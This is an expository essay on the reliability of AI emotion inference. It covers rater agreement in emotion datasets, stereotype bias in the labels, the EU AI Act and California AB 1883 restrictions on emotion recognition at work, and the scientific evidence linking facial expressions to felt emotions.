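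The actor study allows a rough estimate of how strongly a scowl indicates anger. The actors scowled in about 30% of the 128 angry scenes, or some 38 photographs. If half of all scowls came from other scenes, about 38 of the remaining 476 photographs also showed one, or 8%. A scowl was therefore real evidence of anger. It was nearly four times as common in angry scenes, and seeing one raised the chance that the scene was angry from 21% to 50%. But if only one person in twenty is angry at any given moment in a work meeting, a scowl there would raise the chance of anger only to about one in six, at the same rates.

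### What the crop cuts out

The overseer's helper sees only the crop in an emotion report, and so judges the face without context, like the people who rated the actors' faces alone. If the reading depended on something outside the crop, the helper may reject a correct reading or accept a wrong one.

Suppose a colleague has just announced that a woman's project will close. She keeps her face almost still, except for her raised brows, and everyone at the table can see that she is worried. A model that had the whole recording reports that she looks anxious and attaches a box around her face as evidence. The helper opens the crop, sees a fairly calm woman with raised brows, and says the picture doesn't support the claim. The report was right, but the box left out the context that supported it.

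Suppose the man across the table is squinting at a slide in tiny print, with his brows lowered, and the model reports that he looks angry. The helper sees a textbook scowl in the crop and can even confirm action unit 4 (lowered brows), so the overseer accepts a false report that anyone who saw the slide would have rejected. The helper's agreement is weak confirmation because the model relied on the face and the helper has only the face, so both lack the same information.

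A box around the whole table would restore the slide and the colleagues' faces, but not what the colleague said. Le Mau and colleagues also count a person's goals, past experience and bodily condition as context, which a camera can't record.

More context doesn't guarantee a true reading. Chen and Whitney had no independent measure of what their characters felt, so they used ratings from viewers who could see everything as the best available standard. Viewers who watch a colleague's farewell party with one guest blurred out might all agree that the guest is sad, because people at farewells often are, even if that guest is glad the colleague is leaving.

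## The view that emotion labels describe what observers perceive

Many people who build emotion datasets take no side between basic emotion theorists and constructionists. They ask observers what emotion a person seems to have and record the answers. The labels therefore describe perceived emotion, which some researchers call apparent emotion. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody can reliably infer a person's true emotions from the material in these datasets, so the task is to predict the annotators' labels.

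On this view, an emotion report is correct if enough observers would agree with it, whatever the person feels. Both camps can accept data on observers' impressions, because neither denies that observers have them. But someone still has to decide how many observers to ask, which ones, and what to do when they disagree.

### Five raters and one label

Suppose five raters listen to the man's voice from 02:14 to 02:19. Three answer "angry", one "frustrated" and one "neutral". Dataset builders usually keep the most common answer, so they would label the clip "angry", which matches 60% of the raters.

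The raters agree with each other less than that. Five people form ten pairs, and only the three pairs within the "angry" group gave the same answer, so two raters picked at random agree 30% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

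If raters used eight labels equally often, two raters would match by chance 12.5% of the time. A dataset of clips like this one would then have a kappa of (0.30 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or 0.2.

If three of five raters call a clip angry, one calls it frustrated and one calls it neutral, a majority vote gives it the same label as a clip that all five called angry. An overseer who reads only "angry" can't tell the two clips apart, and doesn't learn that one listener heard no emotion. A distribution (60% angry, 20% frustrated, 20% neutral) keeps that information. It also shows that four of the five heard some kind of displeasure, so "he sounds displeased" would be a safer report than "he sounds angry".

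The distribution still depends on the list of answers. Without "frustrated" on the list, the fourth rater might well have picked "angry". The label would then match 80% of the raters, and six in ten pairs of raters would agree, although what each rater heard had not changed. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a method for training language models on ambiguous labels, turns individual ratings of Reddit comments into distributions. It first merges 27 fine-grained emotions into Ekman's six, which makes the distributions easier to predict but removes some of the disagreement they could have recorded.

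Five raters are also too few to give a precise percentage. If three of the five say "angry", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar listeners who would say so runs from about 15% to 95%. It is reasonable to guess from such a panel that most people hear anger, but not to claim that 60% do.

### How raters label speech

The MSP-Podcast corpus applies this procedure to 267,905 stretches of speech from English-language podcasts. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) summarises ten years of work on it. Raters need some context to judge emotion, but the emotion may change during a longer stretch, so each lasts between 2.75 and 11 seconds. At least five raters heard each stretch, and each rater picked one main emotion from anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt and neutral, or typed a word of their own.

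The published label is the most common answer, which need not be a majority. If five votes split two, one, one and one, the answer with two votes becomes the label, with only 40% of the vote. For 48,180 stretches, or 18%, no single answer got the most votes.

Kappa for the whole corpus was 0.411, which means that two raters gave the same answer roughly half the time. Busso and colleagues used software to find emotional clips, since most podcast speech is neutral. In a part of the corpus where they skipped that step, kappa was lower, at 0.294. They attribute the difference to neutral speech, which raters find harder to agree on. Speech in an ordinary work meeting probably resembles the unfiltered part more than the rest.

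The researchers also tried to raise agreement among raters. In 2021 they found what looked like bots among their online raters, including some that marked every clip in a batch as happy. They removed 430 workers and 44,968 ratings, and moved the work to students at their university. Each week the students received a report ranking their agreement with the other students. Students below a threshold had to re-rate clips on which they had differed from a consistent answer, and then saw the others' answers.

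This reduces careless answers, but it also teaches a careful student with unusual perceptions to answer like everyone else. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a kappa of 0.23 for an earlier version of the corpus. Cleaner data probably explains much of the rise to 0.411, and coaching may explain some of it.

Researchers also filter out disagreement when they score models. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition that used the corpus, reports that the test set excluded clips on which raters could not agree. The test set for such competitions contains the same number of clips for each of the eight emotions, and its kappa is 0.510, the highest of any part of the corpus. A model's score on it therefore comes from unusually clear cases,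 and an overseer who applied that score to the clips from a meeting would trust the model too much.

The corpus does preserve the disagreement, because Busso and colleagues release every individual rating. Raters also ticked all the emotions they heard, from a longer list that includes frustration and concern. From this, an overseer could tell whether the five people who rated the man's voice heard different things or all heard a mixture of anger and frustration.

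Raters often score valence and arousal as well, and dataset builders average the scores. On the corpus's scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), an average of 4 can come from two raters who answer 1 and two who answer 7, or from four raters who heard neither positive nor negative emotion.

The older IEMOCAP corpus contains conversations between pairs of actors, and three observers labelled each turn of speech after watching the video. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, asked six of the actors to label their own improvised scenes. Adding any actor's labels to the observers' lowered kappa, a measure of agreement, while adding another observer's usually raised it. The actors typed in a word of their own, such as "irritation", for 9.6% of turns, compared with 1.4% for the observers. On numerical scales such as valence and arousal, though, the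 actors were about as close to the observers as the observers were to each other. Much of the mismatch was therefore about which word to use. On a strict version of the view, the mismatch doesn't count as an error, because the labels only recorded what the observers perceived.

### How raters label photographs of people

EMOTIC is a widely used set of 23,571 photographs of people in everyday situations. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes its labels as records of "apparent" emotional states. A rater sees the whole photograph with a red box around the person to be labelled, considers 26 emotion categories one by one and ticks each one that applies. The rater may use everything outside the box, which matters a great deal for the more than a quarter of people whose faces are partly hidden or too blurred to read.

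The researchers started with about 400 emotion words and grouped the ones they thought nobody could tell apart in a single picture. "Anxious" falls under "disquietment", together with "nervous", "worried", "upset" and "tense". If a model reports that the woman in the meeting is anxious rather than tense, labels like these can't confirm that it chose the right word.

Kosti and colleagues measured agreement on a set of images in which five raters labelled each person. More than half of the images had a kappa above 0.30, which they consider significant agreement for a subjective task. In one example, raters consistently saw affection, happiness and pleasure in the same person but differed over excitement and engagement. Some of these differences may not be real disagreements, since a rater may have left "engagement" unticked because they didn't think it worth mentioning.

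About 70% of the images in EMOTIC went into the training set, and each of those has only one rater, so agreement between raters can't be measured for them. A model trained on EMOTIC therefore learns mostly from single opinions, although on this view a label stands for what observers in general perceive.

Before they could contribute, the raters also had to pass a test in which they completed a questionnaire on emotional skills and labelled two sample images. The researchers had a list of acceptable answers for those images. Later, every batch of 20 images contained two control images, and the researchers dropped anyone who labelled those incorrectly. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they also select raters who agreed with the researchers about what some images show.

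Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) had experts rate synthetic faces and found an average weighted kappa of 0.20 between pairs of annotators. It calls this moderate agreement, which seems too high a rating for that score.

Researchers who train models on such labels can easily forget how much the raters disagreed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 20 general-purpose models on 11,072 faces from four established datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the label 61.55% of the time. The researchers describe the labels as "verifiable ground-truth answers" and built a training method that rewards a model for matching them. If three raters out of five called a face angry, the model gets no reward for giving the other two raters' answer, so it learns to say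 "angry" as firmly as if all five had agreed.

### When raters share a stereotype

High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right about what the person feels. If every rater assumes that a frowning man is angry and a frowning woman is upset, kappa will be perfect even if the labels are wrong.

Herbert and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment in which Condry and Condry showed people the same emotional responses by infants. Observers who thought the infant was a boy tended to describe the behaviour as anger, and those who thought it was a girl tended to call it fear. The difference must therefore have come from the observers.

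That result is awkward for the view because labels recording those answers would accurately report what observers perceived, and so would count as correct. A model tested on them would score better by reproducing the stereotype than by ignoring the infant's sex.

Herbert and colleagues tested whether language models have picked up such habits. They took 1,000 captions of EMOTIC photographs and wrote versions about a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender. They then asked six models to choose from the 26 emotions using only the captions. For GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA, no emotion was significantly more common for one gender than for the other. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA each showed a difference for at least one emotion.

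Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased, but their numbers don't support this well. Only 4 of the 155 comparisons between men and women passed the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about 8. The test could also miss a real bias because it compares totals. If changing the gender moved ten captions into "anger" and ten others out of it, the total would stay the same.

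A second experiment found much larger differences. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on 200 captions about women, with human raters' labels, and another copy on 200 captions about men. Both copies then labelled the same 1,000 captions with all mention of gender removed. The table shows how many captions each copy labelled with each of six emotions.

| Emotion | Copy trained on women | Copy trained on men |
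|---|---|---|
| Suffering | 79 | 20 |
| Fatigue | 71 | 24 |
| Doubt or confusion | 76 | 25 |
| Surprise | 102 | 36 |
| Fear | 23 | 59 |
| Disquietment | 76 | 188 |

The copy trained on men used "disquietment", the category that includes "anxious", two and a half times as often. So whether a model labels the woman in the meeting "anxious" could depend partly on whose pictures it was trained on.

The experiment can't show that the raters were prejudiced. The photographs of men and women may have shown different situations, and Herbert and colleagues point out that 200 random captions may cover the emotions unevenly. The result for fear is also the opposite of what the infant experiment would suggest.

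They tried several ways to reduce the differences in the Mistral model. An instruction to disregard gender bias didn't help. Adding an example in which a man and a woman got the same labels increased the number of emotions with significant differences from one to five. Training on a male and a female version of each caption, with the same labels for both, removed every significant difference. This training makes a model treat men and women alike, but it can't correct the labels, because both versions keep the original raters' judgments.

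### Emotion in music

A listener can recognise a song as sad and still enjoy it, so a dataset builder has to decide whether to ask raters which emotion the music expresses or which emotion they feel when they hear it. If one panel answered the first question and another answered the second, they could give the same recording opposite labels and both be correct.

Disagreement also means something different for each question. If four listeners say a piece expresses grief and a fifth says it expresses joy, the fifth may have missed something, such as the slow tempo or the words. But if she says it makes her happy because she danced to it at her wedding, she isn't wrong. A majority label for aroused emotion describes only the most common reaction.

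*Music and art* (2025), which matches pieces of music with paintings, points out that pictures can also show people with emotions of their own. In an example from Kosti and colleagues, an athlete photographed just after losing looks sad, but a fan of the winning team may be happy to see the photograph. The survey by Zhang and colleagues treats predicting a viewer's emotional response to artworks, landscapes and films as a separate task from inferring the state of a person whose face is shown.

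A short clip of music leaves out what came before it, and often much of the mood. Ravel's *Boléro* repeats its melodies for about a quarter of an hour and grows steadily louder. Any ten seconds sound fairly even, but the tension builds over the whole piece. A helper with a short clip can check the loudness, the tempo and perhaps the key.

Raters can track a changing mood by judging a long recording continuously. Busso and colleagues describe a companion to their podcast corpus in which raters did this for segments of 10 to 20 minutes, producing a curve of perceived valence and arousal over time. A similar curve for a piece of music would show where listeners thought the mood had changed. But at each point those listeners would have heard everything up to that moment, unlike a helper who plays only the few seconds where the curve is steepest.

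### The mood of pictures and scenes

ArtEmis is the largest collection of emotional responses to art that researchers commonly use. It has 454,684 responses to 80,031 artworks, according to *ProFocus* (2026). Each response has one of nine emotion labels and an explanation, in the viewer's own words, of why the picture made them feel that way. *Understanding of Emotion Perception from Art* (2021) gives the example of the *Mona Lisa*, which viewers labeled with different emotions for different reasons.

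An overseer can learn much more from explanations of this kind than from a box. One viewer might find the *Mona Lisa*'s smile comforting and another unsettling, but both would draw the same box around her mouth.

In other pictures, the mood comes from the relation between parts. *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, long attributed to Bruegel, shows a farmer ploughing above a calm, sunlit bay. In a corner, two small legs disappear into the water. The picture is disturbing because the pleasant morning goes on while someone drowns, and a box around only the farmer or only the legs would not show both.

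Some of a picture's mood may come from outside the frame. Another dataset, WikiArt Emotions, contains raters' labels for 4,105 artworks based on the image alone, the title alone and the two together. A viewer who doesn't know the title of the Icarus painting may never notice the legs. A family dinner in a film can be cosy or ominous depending on the soundtrack, which no box around part of the image can include.

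Raters seem to agree more about what is in a picture than about its mood. *Attribute-Grounded Selective Reasoning for Artwork Emotion Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.944 for visual attributes such as brushstroke, colour and light, and 0.785 for emotion. The emotion score is high for this field, perhaps because raters chose between only two classes each for valence and arousal instead of using a scale.

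The mood that a dataset records also depends on how its builders combine the answers. *A Commonsense Reasoning Framework for Explanatory Emotion Attribution, Generation and Re-classification* (2021) explains that WikiArt Emotions keeps a label if at least 40% of responses chose it. The builders also offer versions with thresholds of 30% and 50%, so the same painting can be labeled sad in one version and not in another. *Music and art* turned the answers for each painting into a single valence score, weighted by how many raters had chosen each emotion. A painting that half the raters found joyful and half found sad would score near the middle, as would one that left them all unmoved.

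Viewers from different cultures often disagree about the mood of a picture. *ArtECulture* (2026) collected labels for 6,792 artworks from English, Chinese and Arabic speakers, with about 4.5 raters per picture in each group. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.306 and 0.324. The most common answer was the same in all three groups for only 13.6% of the pictures, and different in each group for 20.3%. Agreement between the groups, measured by kappa, was 0.088.

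With so few raters per group, two panels from the same culture would also pick different labels fairly often. But combining several people's answers cancels out some individual quirks, so if the three groups saw the pictures alike, their combined labels should agree at least as well as individual raters do within a group. The combined labels agree much less than that, so the difference between the groups is probably real, although part of it may come from emotion words that don't translate exactly.

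### Where no further fact may exist

Defenders of the view have a good reply to the stereotype objection for music and pictures. Raters can share an error only if there is a fact for them to get wrong, such as whether an infant is angry or the woman in the meeting is anxious. An empty landscape has no feelings, so there may be no fact about its mood beyond how people respond to it. If most English speakers find a painting peaceful and most Chinese speakers find it lonely, neither group has misread it. Agreement within a group then makes the report true for that group.

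This view seems right as far as it goes, but any five raters can still be wrong. All five might overlook the legs in the Icarus painting and call it peaceful, and most of them would surely change their answer once somebody pointed the legs out. That suggests their first answer was a mistake, and that the better standard is what attentive viewers from a particular audience would say. A quick panel provides only an estimate of what those viewers would say. The artist's intention is a separate fact, which matters for reports that claim to describe it.

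A report on a painting or a song can therefore be complete if it specifies the audience, as in "most English-speaking viewers find this picture sad". The equivalent report on the woman, "most people who watched the meeting would call her anxious", doesn't tell the reader whether she is anxious. Few people who read "she looks anxious" in a meeting summary will distinguish looking anxious from being anxious. Even Herbert and colleagues, who state that their labels record only apparent emotion, asked the models for "the most likely emotions this person feels".

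## The view that emotion inference should be barred where it has consequences

People who hold the fourth view would bar employers, schools and, in some versions, the police from using AI to infer emotions, whichever theory of expression is right. They care mainly about the decisions people make based on those inferences. For example, a manager who reads that the woman on the left looked anxious may decide not to let her present to the client. The European Union and California have both put part of this view into law.

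One argument is that the science is too weak to justify acting on these reports. In recital 44 of the EU's AI Act, one of the opening passages that give the reasons for the law, the legislators object to the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition. These criteria are similar to those in the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. For instance, if people in a work meeting scowl at the rates found in the actors' photographs, most of those who scowl aren't angry.

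Unequal power makes such errors more dangerous. An employee can't easily refuse to appear on camera in a meeting called by her manager, who may also decide her pay. On the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, the legislators warn that these systems could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* also lists risks to workers' data protection, health and safety.

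The employee also has almost no way to contest the report. She could use the door log to dispute a claim that she arrived late, but she can only deny a claim that she was anxious, and a manager may expect an anxious person to deny it. The box around her face doesn't help her, because it shows her raised brows, which she doesn't dispute.

Some commentators think that the EU ban relies too heavily on the weakness of the science and would lose its justification if the technology improved. *Teaching without emotions*, a commentary on the ban in education, rejects this reading. The legislators set no level of accuracy that would make emotion inference acceptable. They banned it because it is intrusive where power is unequal. A perfectly accurate system would make no false reports, but it would be more intrusive, since an employee could no longer keep her feelings to herself. Anyone who accepts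 only the scientific argument should therefore want the ban to lapse if the evidence changes, but the argument from power would still be a reason to keep it.

### The EU's ban at work and in education

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling a system for these settings as well as using one.

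The article doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from such data, to keep it consistent with the definition. They interpret biometric data broadly, to include faces, voices, posture and even the way someone types. They also extend the ban to inferring intentions, although the article mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could adopt either reading.

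Under Recital 18, detecting a smile, frown or raised voice isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, such as concluding that a smiling person is happy. A television station may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a pilot or driver who is getting tired.

The meeting summary from the first section could contain any of the following statements.

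| Statement about the meeting | Likely treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Her brows are raised | Allowed, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion |
| She looks anxious | Banned |
| She looks tired | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state |
| His voice is louder after 02:14 | Allowed, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion |
| His tone turns hostile (from his voice) | Banned |
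| His remarks are hostile (from the transcript) | Outside the ban, because a transcript isn't biometric data |

The distinction between description and inference matches the difference between what a cropped image can and can't show, but the other distinctions match it less well. The crop can't show whether the woman is anxious or tired, yet an employer may collect a reading of tiredness but not one of anxiety. An employer might relabel emotions to avoid the ban, and the Commission partly anticipates this by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion.

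The transcript creates a larger gap. A company could delete the recording, run the text through a language model and still get a report that the man was hostile. That report would not be based on how he sounded, but it could damage his career just as much.

In an example very close to the imaginary meeting, the Commission says that employers may not use AI to monitor the emotional tone of hybrid teams from the voices and images in their video calls, even though such systems typically aim to prevent conflict and help colleagues understand one another. A company that asked a multimodal model to include each participant's mood in its summary would almost certainly break this rule. It is less clear whether the company would break it by asking only for a summary, if the model then added "looks anxious". The definition depends on the system's purpose, so the company could argue that it never meant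 to infer emotions, though that argument would be much weaker once a manager had used the remark.

The Commission also interprets "workplace" broadly, giving contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants the same protection as employees. A call centre may track its customers' anger, for instance to help its agents cope, but not the agents' own anger. It may also use emotion recognition to train an agent if nobody in human resources sees the results and they can't affect a promotion. In education, an online exam system may track a student's eyes to detect cheating but may not infer that the student is anxious.

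The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. An employer can't use them to detect burnout or depression among staff or to monitor general stress. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify. An employer may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if the stress poses a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess that person's performance.

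### What the EU allows elsewhere, and from when

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as "high-risk". Companies that make or use high-risk systems must, among other things, keep records and have competent people oversee the output. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also put smartwatches in this category if they use signals such as heart rate to detect feelings.

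*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The duty to tell people about emotion recognition took effect on schedule. It is in Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page. The Omnibus gave extra time under that article only to older systems that generate synthetic content, which must mark their output by 2 December 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists a wearable that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions as systems whose users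 must be told. For 16 months, a shop that infers emotion from its customers' faces must inform them and comply with data protection law, but doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

A notice that emotion recognition is running helps a customer who can leave the shop, but it helps an overseer less because it gives no reason to believe what the system reports.

### California's AB 1883

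California's law covers only employment. It became law on 30 September 2026 and contains no starting date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that new state laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, which here is 1 January 2027.

CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the law's enacted text and earlier drafts. The law bars employers from using AI workplace surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. A surveillance tool is anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour other than through direct observation by a person. The law also binds public employers, including cities and the University of California.

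This definition covers more than biometric data. An employer who uses AI to look for resentment in employees' emails, or hostility in a meeting transcript, would probably break the Californian law but not the EU ban. The Californian law is otherwise narrower. It protects current employees, so it doesn't appear to cover job applicants, and it doesn't cover students. An earlier draft included independent contractors, but legislators removed them.

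An earlier draft of the law would have banned tools "capable of" inferring emotions. The enacted version drops that wording and bans using a tool to infer emotions, so an employer may buy meeting software with an emotion feature and leave the feature switched off.

The safety exception is hard to interpret. The law doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety", but it doesn't define safety. The exception could mean that ordinary safety cameras remain legal as long as they don't infer emotions, or that an employer may infer emotions whenever the purpose is safety. The drafting history favours the second reading, because legislators deleted a condition that denied the exception to AI that inferred workers' emotions. Under the second reading, an employer could claim that detecting delivery drivers' anger prevents accidents. A separate exemption covers aircraft development and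 defence work where federal law or a binding federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one meeting or one person at one meeting. If an employer used one tool to analyse 12 employees at 50 weekly meetings, the maximum penalty would be $500 if violations are counted by tool and $300,000 if they are counted by person at each meeting. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

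Lawyers disagree about whether employees can sue. An earlier draft expressly allowed workers to sue for damages, but legislators struck that paragraph out. The official summary of the enacted law mentions enforcement only by the commissioner and public prosecutors, but the penalty clause says "an employee" may recover a penalty from the employer, payable to that employee. The deletion is strong evidence that the law creates no general right to sue for damages, though an employee's lawyer could cite the penalty clause to argue that employees can sue. California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek certain Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, may offer another route.

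### What companies have done themselves

Microsoft acted before either law, announcing in June 2022 that it would withdraw the Azure Face features that inferred emotional states from photographs. The company cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until June 2023. Microsoft kept the capability for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

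Azure Face returned a separate score for each of eight emotions, so Microsoft could remove the scores. A general-purpose multimodal model has no separate emotion feature to remove, because it uses the same ability to describe a face as worried as it does to describe a hat. Laboratories have therefore mostly restricted what customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 closely follow the EU ban, forbidding the inference of people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 also restricts systems for inferring emotions, and not only in those two settings.

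A laboratory's rules on emotion inference apply to customers even in countries with no law on the subject. But the laboratory can change its rules at any time, and it may never learn that a model's description of an employee's face was copied from a meeting summary into a personnel file. The employee has no contract with the laboratory and usually can't enforce the rules.

### Objections and replies

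Critics point out that these rules don't cover most emotion reports. A model may caption a holiday photograph "a worried woman at an airport" without breaking either law, and neither law helps the overseer decide whether to believe the caption. Supporters can reply that they never meant to regulate vocabulary. They can argue that the law should intervene where a wrong report might make someone lose their job, which rarely happens because of a caption in a photo album.

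The reply works as long as the words are not reused outside the document they were written for. A sentence such as "she seemed upset" can appear in a summary that nobody meant as an assessment and be copied into a promotion file a year later. The Commission's rule for call-centre training depends on who sees the results and what the results can affect. A company could apply the same idea here by removing emotion words from any summary that managers can search.

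A stronger objection is that a blanket ban would deny blind people impressions that sighted people would still have. Sighted people at a meeting can't help forming an impression of their colleagues' faces, and some of the blind people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey used AI to get a similar impression from photographs. Limiting the tool to physical descriptions would help only partly, because few people would want to hear "lip corners raised, cheeks raised" during a conversation when "smiling warmly" would do.

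Supporters have largely accepted this objection. In its guidelines, the Commission says that emotion recognition may improve access for blind or deaf employees and students, and places this use under the medical exception. That exception is an awkward fit, because the guidelines restrict therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and an ordinary description app isn't one. A blind employee would have more security if the EU had written accessibility into the Act as a separate exception.

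California's law has no accessibility exception. A blind employee who uses her own phone to read her colleagues' moods probably doesn't violate it, because the law restricts employers. An employer who gave her camera glasses that described those moods might be using a surveillance tool on her colleagues. Treating the glasses like a manager's monitoring system would be odd, since she wants to follow the conversation and has no power over anyone's pay. Her colleagues still have an interest in not being recorded, and the glasses may misread their moods.

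The EU's treatment of the police is the hardest part of its law to defend. The ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so police may still use emotion recognition on suspects or in crowds, subject to other laws. The Act classes polygraphs and similar police tools as high-risk, but doesn't ban them. It also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime from the duty to tell people about emotion recognition. A suspect in an interview room has less power than most employees and more to lose from a false report that he seemed deceptive, so the arguments for the workplace ban apply to him at least as strongly.

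Defenders can point out that Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and that the high-risk duties will eventually require human oversight. But an officer who oversees the system has no better access to a suspect's feelings than a manager has to an employee's. The objection suggests that the EU's own reasons support a wider ban, and it doesn't count against prohibition as such.

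Opponents of prohibition can also argue that managers judged people's moods long before AI, often badly, and that a ban merely protects their guesses from competition. A model might be less biased than a particular manager. This argument has some merit, but a manager who thinks an employee looks anxious can ask her about it, and usually forgets most of what he noticed. Software can apply the same mistaken rule to every employee in every meeting and store the results in a form that looks like a measurement.

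Neither law stops the manager from guessing at emotions himself. An employer can comply by removing "looks anxious" and keeping "her brows were raised throughout the budget discussion". The manager can still conclude from that line that she can't handle pressure, and he has even less context than the model had.

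## How closely expressions track what people feel

The EU's legislators banned emotion recognition at work partly because they doubted it was reliable. Basic emotion theorists think faces and voices do signal what people feel. Matching experiments can't settle the disagreement, because they test only the observers. To settle it, researchers have to establish what someone feels and then record what that person's face or voice does.

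Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed this research in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*. Barrett has taken a side in the dispute, but she had four co-authors. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, she recalls that they weren't sure they could agree on what the data showed. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies.

### Four criteria

Someone who sees a scowl and concludes that the person is angry is inferring a cause from a facial movement. Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for making such inferences safely.

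Reliability means that people usually make the expression when they feel the emotion. If a man gets angry ten times in a month and scowls eight of those times, his scowl is a reliable sign of anger.

An expression is specific to an emotion if people seldom make it when they don't feel that emotion. Raised brows have low specificity because they can accompany fear, surprise or awe, and people in various cultures also raise them to greet a friend, give thanks, flirt or say yes.

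Generalisability means the pattern holds in other studies, settings and populations. A wide-eyed, gasping face is the proposed expression of fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat to attack.

Reading an emotion from an expression is valid if the person really has that emotion. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a biscuit, took it away and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. But the babies might have been confused or generally upset. Years later, members of the same team concluded that such facial movements indicate distress in general.

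The reviewers adapted their cutoffs for reliability and specificity from Haidt and Keltner. They treated rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

### Measuring what someone feels

Most researchers ask people what they feel, but Park and colleagues warned that people may hide an emotion, overlook it or lack the words for it. People's answers also depend on what they believe about themselves.

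Researchers can also stage a situation and assume that it produces the intended emotion. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment on fear that used the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson is about to attack his wife with an axe. Only two viewers reported fear alone, while 14 reported only disgust and 11 reported surprise. If the experimenters had assumed that everyone was afraid, they would have been wrong about at least 25 people. Both viewers who reported fear made the expected face, but only one of the 14 who reported disgust and none of the 11 who reported surprise did.

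Nobody has to judge whether heart rate, breathing or sweating has risen, but someone still has to decide what a rise means. Barrett and colleagues cite Siegel and colleagues' (2018) statistical summary of many experiments as evidence that no emotion has a consistent bodily pattern. In anger, for instance, people may sweat more, less or the same amount. This may be because anger has such varied causes, which in Siegel and colleagues' examples include an unfaithful partner, an overcooked piece of fish and a leaking roof. Brain scans have the same problem, because the patterns one study finds for an emotion tend not to reappear in the next.

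Physiology can't entirely replace self-report either. A researcher looking for the bodily pattern of anger must first know when participants are angry, and usually finds out by asking them.

These measures often disagree about the same person. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reports on people who studied with a computer tutor while software analysed their faces. The software agreed with their self-reports 75.6% of the time, after the researchers grouped similar emotions such as anger and frustration. Agreement was 84% for happiness but only 7.14% for surprise, so the overall figure depends on which emotions were common. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, agreed with the face software 60% of the time and with self-reports 41% of the time. Agreement was higher for emotions rated 5 out of 5 than for those rated 3 or 4, so strong emotions may be easier to measure.

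### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues rated the evidence that people make the expected faces when they have an emotion (reliability) and not otherwise (specificity).

| People and setting | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in a laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| Adults in developed countries, spontaneous, in everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
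| Adults in developed countries, posing | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, spontaneous | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adults in remote societies, posing | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Newborns, infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
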